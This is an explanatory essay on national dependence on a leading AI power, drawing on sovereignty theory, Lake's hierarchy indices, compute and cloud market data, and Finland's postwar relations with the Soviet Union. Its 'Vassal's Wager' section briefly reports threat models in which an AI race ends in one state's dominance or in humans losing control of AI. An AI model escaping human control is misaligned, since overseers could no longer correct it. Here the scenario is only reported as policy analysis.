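# Finlandization, protectorates and client states as models for dependence on a leading AI power

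## What it means to call a country an AI vassal

An "AI vassal" is a country that relies so heavily on another country's artificial intelligence that critics doubt whether it still governs itself. Politicians, economists and AI researchers use the phrase, along with "digital colony" and "client state", for countries without their own frontier AI, meaning the most capable models available at a given time. Most of those models come from the United States and China. The risk of such dependence became concrete in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to cut foreign users off from its most advanced models, as Horelli (2026) reported in *The Kill Switch*.

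People who call a country an AI vassal may have either of two situations in mind, present dependence or a decisive AI lead. Present dependence means that the country buys its chips, computing, models and software from foreign firms, and that those firms or their governments could raise the price, change the terms or stop the supply. A decisive AI lead, which may never come, would be an advantage in AI so large that no other state or coalition could resist its holder. A dependent country can look for another supplier today, but under a decisive lead it would have nobody else to turn to. Market shares are good evidence of present dependence but have little bearing on whether a decisive lead will ever exist.

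### Sovereignty and the ways of losing part of it

Sovereignty is the right to make final decisions within a territory without answering to any outside authority. Every member of the United Nations formally has it. But weaker states have often given up part of it, and the usual names for these arrangements depend on which part they gave up.

| Term | What the stronger power holds | What the weaker side keeps | Example |
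|---|---|---|---|
| Colony | The government itself | Whatever local offices the ruling power allows | The Belgian Congo |
| Protectorate | Defence and foreign relations, by treaty | Its own ruler and internal government | Brunei, under its 1888 treaty with Britain |
| Vassal | A claim to allegiance and service, often with tribute | Its own ruler and usually its own laws | Wallachia under the Ottoman sultans |
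| Satellite state | The choice of ruling party and political system, by force if needed | Formal independence | Communist Hungary under the Soviet Union |
| Client state | Support that the weaker state needs for its security or survival | Formal independence and room to bargain | South Vietnam under American protection |

These forms of dependence don't fall on a single scale. Brunei signed away control of its foreign policy in 1888 but kept its sultan and his laws. Communist Hungary had a foreign ministry and a seat at the United Nations, but Moscow decided which party could govern, and sent in tanks in 1956 when Hungarians tried to choose for themselves. Cold War Finland fits neither description, and its deference to the Soviet Union became known as Finlandization.

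"Vassal" has moved furthest from its original meaning. A medieval vassal owed a lord allegiance and military service, and the lord owed protection in return. Today people mostly use the word to reproach a dependent ally, and it no longer implies that the stronger country owes protection.

"Hegemon" and "patron" describe the stronger side. A patron supplies protection, goods or technology to a particular weaker state and expects compliance in return. A hegemon sets rules that many states live by, as the United States did for money and trade after 1945, and can do so without governing them. The political economist Susan Strange called this structural power and found it in security, production, finance and knowledge. *The Compute Hierarchy*, from the Abu Dhabi research institute TRENDS, restates her point that a state dominant in even one of these domains can shape other states' choices without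 giving orders. It adds computing power as a fifth domain, on which the other four increasingly rest. On this view, an AI hegemon is a state whose lead in AI lets it set the terms on which other states use the technology.

European governments usually describe their aim as "digital sovereignty", which is a much looser idea than sovereignty in law. The Swiss business school IMD points out that the term has no binding definition in EU law. IMD's working definition includes the freedom to choose among diverse suppliers and to switch between them without excessive cost, a standard that a country could meet while importing nearly everything.

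### The layers of AI dependence

AI depends on several layers of technology, each built on the one below, and a country can be strong in one layer but lack the others.

Chips are the bottom layer, the specialised processors that train and run AI models. Chips from the American company Nvidia make up most of the world's AI computing power, according to the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia designs its chips but relies on other companies to make them, including Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chip manufacturer. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits, as the London institute Chatham House explains in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026). So the United States leads in chips but does not control every step of their production.

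The American lead is much wider in data centres, where the chips are used. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the American share of high-performance AI computing in 2025 at around 75 percent and the European Union's at under 5 percent. China came second, with 15 percent in May 2025 according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. All the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than one Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly reported major cluster in operation.

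Ownership matters as well as location, since a data centre near Frankfurt may belong to a company in Seattle. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Most businesses and ministries don't own such machines but rent them over the internet, as "the cloud". *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Amazon 26 percent of the world cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19, Google 16 and Alibaba, the leading Chinese provider, 4. Europe depends on American providers more than the world as a whole does. Three American firms have 70 percent of its cloud infrastructure, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles, a policy forum. When Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025, systems at the European Commission went offline, according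 to *How the EU became a digital colony* (Schaefer, 2026).

The next layer above the cloud is the models. Segal counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. That count is old for this field, and it omits the change that matters most to dependent countries, the spread of open-weight models. Users can download these models and run them on their own machines. The economist Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, writes that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have significantly narrowed the gap with the American frontier and that Europeans are adopting them widely. A foreign government cannot recall a model already on a customer's own server, though it may be able to keep the customer from getting the next one.

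The top layer consists of applications, the products people use directly. More than 80 percent of Europeans who used an AI chatbot in January 2026 relied on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Schaefer reports. Older office software also matters because it increasingly includes AI features. Germany's public administration runs almost entirely on Microsoft products, and the federal government pays at least a billion euros a year in licence fees, according to *Nein, Europa ist keine Kolonie von Big Tech* ("No, Europe is not a colony of Big Tech"; Hilbig and Dachwitz, 2026).

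Europe imports over 80 percent of the digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property it uses, mainly from the United States, Blancato (2026) writes in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*. This dependence is less one-sided than the figure suggests, because the leading powers also need foreign inputs. Ahmed and Chorev (2026) argue in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that these needs make it harder to turn an AI lead into dominance, and that every state must manage dependence because none can escape it. They also expect the gap between middle powers and great powers to grow, so their argument offers only limited comfort to a country like Italy.

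American companies, rather than the American government, run most of this stack. Segal warns that these companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. A country's patron might then be a company. One precedent is the British East India Company, a trading firm that held Indian rulers in dependence until the Crown took over its role in 1858.

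### Who speaks of vassals and colonies

European politicians mostly say "colony", and they disagree about what would make Europe one. Alexandra Geese, a German Green in the European Parliament, told Schaefer that being a digital colony of the United States was obviously a bad idea and that Europe had a chance to break out. Axel Voss, a German conservative, said that Europe already is one and proposed cutting its dependence on American technology services from 80 percent to 40 by 2030. Voss's target treats colonial status as a matter of market share, but Kenya would still have been a colony if it had bought half its goods outside the British empire. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, warned at Davos that Europe could become "a colony in AI" and import 95 percent of its digital services and AI from America. Mensch has a commercial interest in this warning because he sells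 a European alternative, though that doesn't make him wrong.

Sergey Lagodinsky, another German Green and one of the negotiators of the EU's AI Act, instead called Europe a "digital colony between two AI empires", the United States and China, in a Euronews opinion piece published on 30 June, *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026). But a colony has one owner, and a country between two empires is closer to a border state, which can sometimes play one neighbour against the other. Lagodinsky's remedy also goes beyond buying European. He told Bini (2026), in *L'Ue vuole sovranità tecnologica*, that the push for technological sovereignty has to include environmental limits, regulation and democratic control of digital infrastructure.

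Caffarra, who founded a lobby for European technology called the EuroStack Industry Initiative, prefers "vassalage". Caffarra calls a proposal that America should supply the models and Europe the factories, associated with the analyst Anton Leicht, "a narrative of vassalage". The argument is economic. Profits go to the side with more bargaining power, which depends on having alternatives. A manufacturer that has built one company's model into its whole operation has none, and no contract will protect it for long, because circumstances change and long-term contracts are hard to enforce. This is the most exact of the European claims. On this account, ordinary trade becomes subordination when the buyer can no longer leave, which can be tested by estimating what a switch would cost.

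Outside Europe, the fear is often of becoming a vassal to either the United States or China. Guilherme Schneider, writing about Latin America in Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire*, describes Brazil, Mexico, India and South Africa as trying to avoid "technological vassalage to either Silicon Valley or Shenzhen". Schneider means a slow loss of control over policy as the state's core functions come to run on foreign systems. In one hypothetical case, a government buys AI-driven police cameras on credit from a foreign consortium and later finds that questioning the software would put its financing, technical support and updates at risk.

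Indian business leaders took up the colonial comparison early. In January 2019 Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of the conglomerate Reliance Industries, invoked Gandhi and called for a national movement against "data colonisation". He argued that Indians, not global corporations, should own and control Indian data. The following year Reliance sold stakes in its own digital business to Facebook and Google.

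Chatham House rejects the label for the United Arab Emirates, which has given up on full technological independence and tied itself to American AI in exchange for access to advanced models and a very large data centre project. The Emirates had capital, energy and a useful location to bargain with, and won substantial concessions. Chatham House therefore considers the country dependent on American technology but "a valued partner, not a vassal state". The distinction is fair if "vassal" means a state that only obeys. Yet a formally independent state that depends on a stronger one and bargains over the terms comes close to the standard description of a client state, and clients can do well for as long as the patron needs them. Chatham House itself notes that such a partner has few options if the superpower's priorities shift, may have to adopt the superpower's rules and values, and may be shut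 out of rival blocs' technology.

These speakers show a reliance on foreign firms that would be hard to end, and a client relationship can develop from such reliance. None of them shows that AI has turned a country into a protectorate or a satellite. No government has given a supplier of models control of its foreign relations, and no supplier has installed a ruling party.

### Digital colonialism and its critics

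Academics were using the term "digital colonialism" before chatbots brought it into politics. Michael Kwet developed it in a 2019 *Race & Class* article on South Africa. Kwet argued that American corporations exercise imperial control over the global South through the software, hardware and network connections that digital life depends on. Whoever owns these collects rent and data from everyone who uses them, and shapes what users can do with them.

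In the same year the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias published *The Costs of Connection*, a book about what they call data colonialism. For Kwet, the colonising power is a country acting through its firms. Couldry and Mejias describe companies treating the daily life of people everywhere, including Americans, as a raw material that is free to take, much as colonisers once treated land. The German culture minister Wolfram Weimer was closer to this second idea when he opened the Frankfurt Book Fair in 2025 and applied "digital colonialism" to AI companies that train their models on European cultural works without permission.

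One objection to comparing dependence on AI with colonialism is that European states took their colonies by force, while a ministry that uses American software chose it and paid for it. Couldry and Mejias accept that data colonialism lacks the physical violence of the older kind, but they base the comparison on colonialism's purpose, which was to seize resources. Their answer has some strength where companies take data or books without asking, but little where a customer signs a licence. The objection also has a weakness, because formal consent has often accompanied subordination. Brunei's sultan, for example, signed a treaty. The better test is whether the weaker party can still leave, which a colony could not simply do, and what it would lose by leaving.

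Sven Hilbig and Ingo Dachwitz, who wrote a book on digital colonialism, have a different objection. They think the concept is sound, but that Europe denies historical injustice by applying it to itself. They argue that Europe profits from the digital colonialism that other countries suffer. Three quarters of the world's cobalt, which goes into the batteries of phones, cars and data centres, comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where child labour, fatal accidents and forced evictions accompany the mining. King Leopold II of Belgium plundered the same region for ivory and rubber. They also cite a World Bank estimate that between 154 and 435 million people do the hidden work behind digital services, such as preparing training data and removing violent posts, mostly in countries like India, Kenya and the Philippines. They call Europe's own dependence self-inflicted, a phrase borrowed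 from Kant. If they are right, Europe has a way out that no colony had, because it is free to change its own spending and laws.

### The Vassal's Wager

A decisive AI lead would remove that way out. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could take world politics "from anarchy to hierarchy", where anarchy means that no authority stands above the states. The holder of such an advantage would have no rivals that could hurt it, unlike the Soviet Union and the British Empire, which were strong enough to dominate their neighbours but still faced such rivals.

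*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) examines what would happen to middle powers, countries such as Germany or South Korea that matter in world politics without being superpowers, if no international agreement stops the development of dangerous AI. It supposes that AI systems come to do most of the work of AI research. The country with the best AI then also improves its AI fastest, so its lead grows until it becomes a military one. Superpowers that understand this will race. The race ends in one superpower's unchallengeable dominance, in a war that a lagging power starts before it is too late, or in a loss of control over the AI itself, possibly with human extinction.

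Middle powers can do little to prevent any of this, according to the paper. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold parts of the chip supply chain, but the superpowers could probably replace them within a few years. A few middle powers have large nuclear arsenals, but their threats would be hard to believe because nobody could say exactly which step in AI research should trigger a nuclear strike, and a strike can't be carried out gradually.

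What remains is to pick a superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy the paper names the Vassal's Wager. For the wager to pay off, four things have to go right:

1. The patron reaches overwhelming AI before its rivals.
2. It keeps control of what it has built.
3. It avoids a devastating war with the powers it is overtaking.
4. Having won, it chooses to respect its ally's sovereignty.

The ally controls none of the four steps, and the wager succeeds only if all of them do. If, for illustration, each step had a 70 percent chance once the steps before it had succeeded, the wager would succeed about 24 percent of the time. The fourth step makes the ally a vassal, because if the patron broke its promises, the ally would have "absolutely no recourse". No army, court or rival alliance could make the patron keep them.

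This argument against allying with a superpower is weaker than it looks, because a neutral country would suffer just as much from a runaway AI or a great-power war and would have no more recourse against the winner. Alliance might improve its chances a little, if the patron favored its allies after winning. The argument does support stopping the race, or settling terms before anyone has won it. Forethought, a research group that also expects superintelligence to come from American companies by default, recommends something like the latter. It advises middle powers to use their leverage while the United States still needs them to beat China, since that need will end when the race does.

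The premise is also disputed. Rendall and colleagues take the danger seriously, but they report doubts from others. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Other analysts expect spies to carry any breakthrough abroad before its owner can exploit it. A research lead also takes time to become a military one, because new ideas still have to go through procurement and manufacturing. If these sceptics are right, the patron's lead will stay limited, and its allies will keep some of the bargaining power that clients have always had.

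A middle power could lose ground even if AI never reaches superintelligence. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* also considers a future in which progress levels off early, but frontier companies, still based in the superpowers, automate large parts of other countries' economies. A country in that position would still have an army, elections and a place at international summits, but its government would have much less bargaining power because foreign companies would be doing a large share of the country's work.

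## How political scientists measure degrees of sovereignty

A country whose economy ran on foreign AI could lose most of its bargaining power and remain the legal equal of the United States. Legal equality was the starting point of the theory that dominated the study of international politics in the late twentieth century. Its best-known proponent, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, wrote in 1979 that between sovereign states "none is entitled to command; none is required to obey." On this view, even a weak state was fully sovereign.

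Waltz knew that real cases were messier, but he set them aside because he thought that the great powers shape world politics, and nobody has authority over a great power. In *The New Sovereignty in International Relations* (2003), the political scientist David Lake replies that perhaps only the greatest powers are fully sovereign, and that nearly all other states live with some outside restriction. Diplomats once took such restrictions for granted. When President Woodrow Wilson's advisers prepared for the peace conference after the First World War, one of their studies listed ten types of territory with restricted sovereignty or colonial self-rule, including vassal states. After 1945, as empires lost their legitimacy, it became impolite to classify territories this way, but Lake argues that the relationships themselves continued.

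### Four kinds of sovereignty

Stephen Krasner, another American political scientist, split sovereignty into four kinds that a state can hold separately:

- International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states.
- Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outsiders from decisions about how a country governs itself. It takes its name from the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, though Krasner thinks the principle really dates from the nineteenth century.
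- Domestic sovereignty is a government's actual control of its territory.
- Interdependence sovereignty is its ability to control what crosses its borders, such as goods, people and money.

Taiwan's government firmly controls its territory but has little recognition, while communist Hungary had recognition but lacked Westphalian sovereignty. Krasner found breaches of Westphalian sovereignty throughout modern history, in treaties that dictated how states treated their minorities and in loans that gave outsiders control of the borrower's budget.

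This typology shows what a state has lost but not how much. Lake credits Krasner with an excellent catalogue of exceptions but complains that it offers no way to rank them.

### Authority as a bargain

Lake based his own ranking on a theory of authority, which he set out at length in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009). The theory starts from the point that the lack of a world government doesn't mean no state has authority over another. Lake (2007), in *Escape from the State of Nature*, calls that inference a fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that whatever is true of a whole is true of each part.

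No world law gives one state the right to command another, so Lake explains this right as the result of an exchange and calls it relational authority. The patron provides order, meaning protection from violence, reasonably secure property and some assurance that others will keep their promises. The people of the weaker state value this order enough to obey the commands needed to maintain it, and come to see those commands as rightful. The patron may then punish disobedience, and other states that benefit from the same order accept the punishment. The bargain lasts only as long as both sides keep to it.

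A patron's authority over a weaker state normally covers some decisions and not others. The weaker state may accept that its patron can forbid an alliance with a rival, yet deny that the patron can order it into a war. The more decisions the patron has the right to command, the deeper the hierarchy. Lake's 2003 article places these relationships on separate scales for security and economics.

| Security relationship | What the patron decides | Nearest economic equivalent |
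|---|---|---|
| Alliance | Nothing; each ally keeps its own decisions | Market exchange |
| Sphere of influence | Whom the weaker state may cooperate with on security, as the United States did in Latin America under the Monroe Doctrine | Economic zone, where the patron's firms get privileges that others lack |
| Protectorate | Foreign affairs, as the United States has done for Micronesia since 1986 | Dependency, where the patron controls foreign trade policy or the currency |
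| Informal empire | Foreign affairs and any domestic matter that bears on security, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe | No settled name |
| Empire | Nearly everything | Economic union |

A third scale, for politics, runs from human rights covenants that apply equally to all states to full outside control over who may take part in political life. A country can stand at different points on different scales. Lake argues that Saudi Arabia moved well up the security scale when it let in American forces for the Gulf War of 1991, but hardly moved on the economic one.

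### Lake's four indicators

Lake then had to find numbers that could measure authority, which he managed only for the United States from 1950 to 2000. His method, described in *Regional hierarchy* (Lake 2009), uses two indicators for security and two for economics.

1. Troops abroad. Lake divides the number of American military personnel in a country by its population. Troops let Washington draw the host into a conflict, and also restrain it, as they did in South Korea.
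2. Lack of independent alliances. Lake counts a country's allies that are not also allies of the United States, adds one, and divides 1 by the result. A country with no outside allies scores 1, and a country with three scores 0.25. A country with no American alliance gets zero.
3. Exchange rate. Countries go on a four-step scale, from a floating currency through a gradually adjusted dollar peg and a fixed dollar rate to outright use of the dollar or a currency board, which backs the local money with dollars. Each step gives Washington more control over the country's monetary policy.
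4. Trade dependence. Lake takes a country's trade with the United States as a share of its GDP and subtracts the same shares for Britain, France, Russia and China, the other permanent members of the UN Security Council. If the result is negative he records a zero.

These four numbers are in different units, so Lake normalises them by dividing each by the highest value any country reached in 1995. The top country that year therefore scores 1. Panama had the highest value for troops and Canada for trade. To get a security index, he adds the two security scores and divides by the highest 1995 total, which was also Panama's. He calculates the economic index the same way, using Canada's total, the highest that year.

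Suppose Panama scored the maximum of 1 on both security indicators, for a total of 2. A country with no outside allies and half as many American troops per head would total 1.5, which divided by 2 gives an index of 0.75. Scores from other years can exceed 1, because some countries once hosted far more troops than Panama did in 1995.

The alliance indicator counts only written treaties, so Israel, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia score zero, as Lake admits, although the United States has protected all three.

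### What subordinates do differently

If the bargain is real, states under American authority should behave differently from states outside it. Lake reports that subordinate states spend less on defence, trade more openly, and are more likely to receive American help in a crisis and to follow the United States into war.

The best-known result is on defence. *Escape from the State of Nature* found that subordinate states spend significantly less on their armed forces relative to GDP. *Rules and Enforcement*, a chapter of online teaching notes, retested this on Lake's published data, using a statistical model better suited to military budgets, and found a coefficient of −1.46 for the security index. The model is logarithmic, so a one-point rise in the index, from no hierarchy to Panama's level in 1995, multiplies expected spending by about 0.23. A country that would otherwise spend 4 percent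 of GDP on defence would spend about 0.9 percent. The margin of error is wide, allowing for a cut of anywhere from 38 to 91 percent. The economic index had no detectable effect, which suggests that trade and currency ties to America did not bring protection.

According to the same notes, states that score high on the security index start fewer military disputes. The predicted chance that a country starts one in a given year falls from as much as 8 percent at the bottom of the index to below 1 percent for the few cases that score between 2 and 3.

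Following a patron into war often requires little of a client state. Nearly all Latin American states followed the United States into both world wars, but many sent no troops. When the United States invaded the Dominican Republic in 1965, the Organization of American States turned the operation into an inter-American force, but the Latin American contingent was always less than 14 percent of the size of the American one. Lake reads such gestures as acknowledgements of the patron's authority, since even a symbolic declaration of war involves some sacrifice.

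Later work complicates the defence finding. Allen, Flynn and Vandusky-Allen (2015) found that NATO members tend to spend more on defence when American deployments in their region are larger. One likely reason is that Washington always pressed its European allies to contribute, and made them explain any shortfall in an annual review. Low defence spending is also hard to interpret, because a government that lets America pay for its defence may simply want to save money, without believing that America has any right to give it orders.

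### Authority, fear or shared interest

A state may do what a stronger state wants because it is afraid, because it wants the same thing, or because it thinks the stronger state is entitled to ask. Hurd separates these three motives in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, and Lake's theory depends on the third. *The New Sovereignty* accepts that force may lie behind authority but holds that a command of the form "do this, or die" is not authority.

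The three motives look alike from outside. Panama, for example, has the highest score on Lake's security index for 1995. American forces, some of them operating from bases already in the country, had invaded in December 1989 and seized its ruler, Manuel Noriega. A garrison would get the same score on the troop indicator whether Panamanians welcomed or feared it.

Lake responds that governments which tolerate a patron's bases for decades and never look for other allies have tacitly accepted its authority. But they may have had no alternative. MacDonald (2017), in *Embedded authority*, points out that Lake himself, in an earlier book, thought freely negotiated hierarchy might burden dominant states too heavily, and so explained such cases by "coercion by technologically superior polities", which is close to what people fear from an AI hegemon.

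Refusals to obey offer better evidence. After Cuba broke with Washington, the Organization of American States voted in 1964 for compulsory sanctions, which Lake takes as a sign that Latin American governments thought the punishment legitimate. Yet those governments could have voted out of fear or their own dislike of communism. Refusals are also rare while authority is working. Lake concedes that a subordinate may anticipate the patron's wishes without being commanded, and that authority has usually begun to fail by the time it is openly challenged.

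Lanoszka's *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* proposes replacing consent as the test with a distinction from republican political theory between coercion and domination. A patron coerces when it uses threats and dominates when it could interfere at will, even if it never does. In the tradition's standard example, a slave with a kind master is still dominated. Domination is easier to check than a government's motives because it depends on what could stop the patron. It also describes the danger of a decisive AI lead better than Lake's contract does.

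Another difficulty is that Lake's contract is between the patron and the citizens of the weaker state, but in many client states nobody asked the citizens. In his later book, *Indirect Rule*, Lake describes a patron that supports one group inside a client state, and that group adopts the policies the patron prefers in return. He documents anti-Americanism as one consequence. This change makes the theory more believable, but it means dropping the claim that subordinates as a whole have consented.

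### Informal empires and separate bargains

Wendt and Friedheim (1995), in *Hierarchy under anarchy*, go further and question whether the weaker state's wishes are its own. They study informal empire, in which states recognise each other as equals but one has real authority over the other. The subordinate state can remain legally sovereign because legal sovereignty consists of rights that other states confer by recognition. Their example is East Germany, whose leaders owed their positions to Moscow. Such a government doesn't weigh Soviet protection against its independence, as a party to a contract would, because its idea of its own interests comes partly from its patron. Shared interests may therefore be a product of the hierarchy rather than a benign explanation for it.

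Lake also scores each relationship in isolation. Nexon and Wright (2007), in *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate*, argue that an empire is a network in which the centre rules through local intermediaries and makes a distinct bargain with each territory. British India, Egypt and Ireland had different terms with London, as Nexon noted in a comment on Crooked Timber's *cooley on nexonwright on empires* (2007). Territories with different terms have few grievances in common, so the centre can divide them without brutality. Rome did this by exploiting cities' rivalries over status.

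Separate bargains also matter for AI. Allies can resist a change together if their patron gives them all the same rules for buying chips and using models, but an ally with its own deal, such as the United Arab Emirates, risks losing that deal by joining the others.

### Japan and Finland on the same scale

Lake names Japan as one of the East Asian countries under the most American hierarchy, and his formulas show why. The United States was Japan's only ally during the Cold War, so Japan gets the full 1 for alliances. Its troop score was small after the large garrisons of the early 1950s left, because the tens of thousands of American troops who remained were few relative to a population of roughly a hundred million. Japan's security index is a little over half of Panama's 1995 level. On the economic side, Japan traded heavily with America and fixed the yen to the dollar from 1949 until the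 early 1970s, which puts it on the third of the four exchange-rate steps.

Finland had no American troops and no American alliance, so its security score is zero, the same as that of a country that no patron had ever pressured. The score is correct because the index measures only American authority. Lake had no comparable data for the Soviet Union.

A fairer test puts the Soviet Union in America's place and uses the same formulas. The troop score is zero after 1956, when Soviet forces left their base near Helsinki. The alliance score depends on a single coding decision, whether to count the 1948 treaty in which Finland promised to resist any German attack on the Soviet Union through its territory. If the treaty counts as an alliance, Finland scores 1 because it had no other allies, and its security index is about 0.5, nearly the same as Japan's; otherwise the index is zero.

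Neither number measures anticipatory compliance, for which Finland became famous. Finnish politicians and editors often avoided offending Moscow before it had asked for anything, and such compliance requires neither a garrison nor a treaty clause. The numbers also don't measure the democracy that Finland kept. On a Soviet version of the security index, the main difference between Finland and Hungary after 1956 would be the Soviet troops in Hungary, but to the people living in the two countries, it mattered at least as much that Finns could vote their government out.

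### Six questions for any dependent state

The gap exists because, although Lake's 2003 article had a political scale, none of the four indicators measures politics and no scale covers what people feel free to say. The indicators also leave out technology. If a ministry could not work for a day without a foreign cloud provider, that dependence would add almost nothing to its country's trade score.

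Six questions can describe a state's degree of sovereignty without reducing it to one number. They are about who has control, which historians can often establish. They leave out whether the weaker side thought that control was rightful, because historians usually can't establish this. A state may have lost control in the area one question covers and kept it in the others.

| Question | What to look for |
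|---|---|
| Who controls defence? | Whose troops are in the country, and whether its own forces can fight without the patron's permission or equipment |
| Who controls foreign policy? | Whether the state can sign treaties and join alliances that the patron dislikes |
| Who controls domestic government? | Who chooses the leaders, and who can remove them |
| Who controls the economy and technology? | Who sets the terms of trade and money, and who could cut off the machines, fuel or software that the country runs on |
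| Who controls public speech? | Whether people can criticise the patron, and what they leave unsaid without any order |
| Who controls the way out? | What leaving would cost, whether the patron could prevent it, and whether the state has anyone else to turn to |

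## Finland and the Soviet Union, 1944–1989

Finland kept its elections after the Second World War while Hungary lost them, largely because the Soviet army never occupied Finland. Both countries had fought alongside Germany against the Soviet Union. In 1945 Soviet troops occupied Hungary, but Finland still had its own army, parliament and pre-war constitution.

### Two wars and an armistice

The Soviet Union attacked Finland in November 1939, starting the Winter War. The Finns held off a far larger army for more than three months, then gave up about a tenth of their territory to end the fighting. In 1941 they joined Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union to win the land back, and by 1944 they were losing again. Jašić (2024), in *Finland's Cold War Neutrality*, puts Finland's dead at nearly 100,000 out of a population of about 4 million. But the Finnish army stopped the Soviet offensive of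 summer 1944, and Stalin needed his divisions for the advance on Berlin.

Under the armistice of 19 September 1944, the Finns carried out the Soviet terms themselves. They withdrew to the 1940 border, gave up the Arctic district of Petsamo, drove German troops out of the north and leased the Porkkala peninsula, close to Helsinki, to the Soviet navy. They also agreed to pay $300 million in reparations, according to Finland 100's *Important dates*, half of an earlier Soviet demand mentioned in Time's *Finland Hard Terms*. An Allied Control Commission under a senior Soviet official, Andrei Zhdanov, supervised the Finns from Helsinki until September 1947.

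Reparations cost Finland more than 2 percent of its national product a year until 1952, according to the Library of Congress Country Studies history of Finland. The Soviets wanted ships and machinery rather than money, so the Finns expanded their shipyards and engineering works, which later exported the same goods at a profit. Finland also had to try eight wartime leaders, and it sent former president Risto Ryti to prison.

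The armistice legalised the Communist Party, and in the election of March 1945 its electoral front won about a quarter of the vote. A communist, Yrjö Leino, became interior minister and took charge of the state police. Communists elsewhere in Eastern Europe used their interior ministries to take over their countries, but in Finland the army still answered to a non-communist president.

### The spring of 1948

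In February 1948, as communists were completing their takeover of Czechoslovakia, Stalin proposed to President Juho Kusti Paasikivi a treaty of friendship and assistance "like the Hungarian-Soviet and Rumanian-Soviet treaties" (Stalin, 1948, *Letter to the State President of Finland, Paasikivi*).

Paasikivi was a conservative who had long argued that Finland could live safely beside Russia only by satisfying its security needs. The proposal did not surprise him. His predecessor, Marshal Mannerheim, had drafted a similar treaty in January 1945 that limited Soviet military help to cases of attack on Finland, or on the Soviet Union through Finland, according to mannerheim.fi. Paasikivi tried to delay the negotiations. He sent a delegation to Moscow but stayed in Helsinki, so that the delegates had to refer every decision to him, and he insisted that parliament approve the result. The delegates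 had instructions to admit Soviet forces only at Finland's request and to keep Finnish troops inside Finland, according to the Reuters report *Soviet-Finnish Treaty*, archived by Papers Past.

Soviet leaders had a second plan in case Paasikivi refused, according to the historian Kimmo Rentola's *YYA and the fear of a coup in spring 1948* on jkpaasikivi.fi (YYA is the treaty's Finnish abbreviation). Zhdanov and another of Stalin's lieutenants, Georgi Malenkov, called the Finnish communist leaders to Moscow and told them to win a majority in parliament. One of them, Hertta Kuusinen, remarked, "At this rate it will take a hundred years." A memorandum drafted with Soviet intelligence outlined a quicker method, which communists had already used in Hungary. The state police would arrest leading opponents for plotting with the West, and an election would then confirm the new balance of power. The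 police went on to show Leino forged evidence of a right-wing conspiracy.

Leino hinted at the danger to the chief of defence on 9 March. Paasikivi brought more troops to Helsinki than the interior ministry's police could have matched, and no coup took place. The CIA later called these events a thwarted coup, but Country Studies says it is unclear whether one was imminent. Rentola's account supports a view between these two, that the preparations were real but Stalin preferred a treaty, and that the communists could not have taken power without substantial Soviet military action.

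Stalin backed down in late March, and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the Finns they could base the treaty on their own draft. By then the Prague takeover had alarmed the West, five Western European countries had signed a defence pact, and Stalin's quarrel with Yugoslavia was getting worse. The two governments signed on 6 April. At the dinner afterwards, one of the Finnish negotiators, Urho Kekkonen, joked that the treaty was "Paasikivi's dictate". Parliament forced Leino out in May. The communists' front fell from 51 seats to 38 in the July election, and the party stayed out of government until 1966.

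### The treaty, article by article

| Part of the treaty | What it provided |
|---|---|
| Preamble | It recorded Finland's desire to stay outside the conflicts of the great powers. |
| Article 1 | If Germany or a state allied with Germany attacked Finland, or attacked the Soviet Union through Finland, the Finns would fight on their own territory. The Soviet Union would help if necessary, on terms that both sides agreed. |
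| Article 2 | The two governments would consult if there was a threat of such an attack. |
| Article 3 | Both sides affirmed the aims of the United Nations. |
| Article 4 | Neither side would join an alliance directed against the other. |
| Article 5 | They would develop their economic and cultural relations. |
| Article 6 | Each would respect the other's sovereignty and stay out of its internal affairs. |
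| Article 7 | They would carry out the treaty in accordance with United Nations principles. |
| Article 8 | The treaty would run for ten years and could then continue. |

The satellites' treaties with Moscow went much further than Finland's. Korhonen (1973), in *Treaty of Friendship, Cooperation and Mutual Assistance*, lists duties to help against any aggressor anywhere, to consult on all important international questions, and to defend socialism, none of which Finland accepted.

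Military aid under Article 1 required an actual attack, and even then Finland had to agree to the terms. Consultation under Article 2 required only a threat, and the article did not settle who had to establish that one existed. Finnish officials expected to use the talks to judge how serious the threat was and whether they needed help, but Jašić explains that the most rigid Soviet interpreters thought the talks would only determine what military aid the Soviet Union would send. The list of possible aggressors grew when West Germany joined NATO in 1955, because every NATO member was then a state allied with Germany. The Soviet government could therefore treat a naval exercise off Denmark as grounds for talks.

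This ambiguity gave the Soviet Union leverage even if it never sent troops. If Finland agreed to military talks, Western governments would conclude that it had joined the Soviet side, and if it refused, it would seem to be breaking the treaty. Finland's best course was to keep Moscow from asking for talks. *Neutrality as Identity?* (Aunesluoma and Rainio-Niemi, 2016) traces the Finnish habit of anticipating Soviet objections to this wish to avoid consultations. Korhonen, a senior Foreign Ministry official, came close to admitting the problem while defending the treaty. He wrote that a party demanding action under such a treaty is in effect accusing the other of not living up to it.

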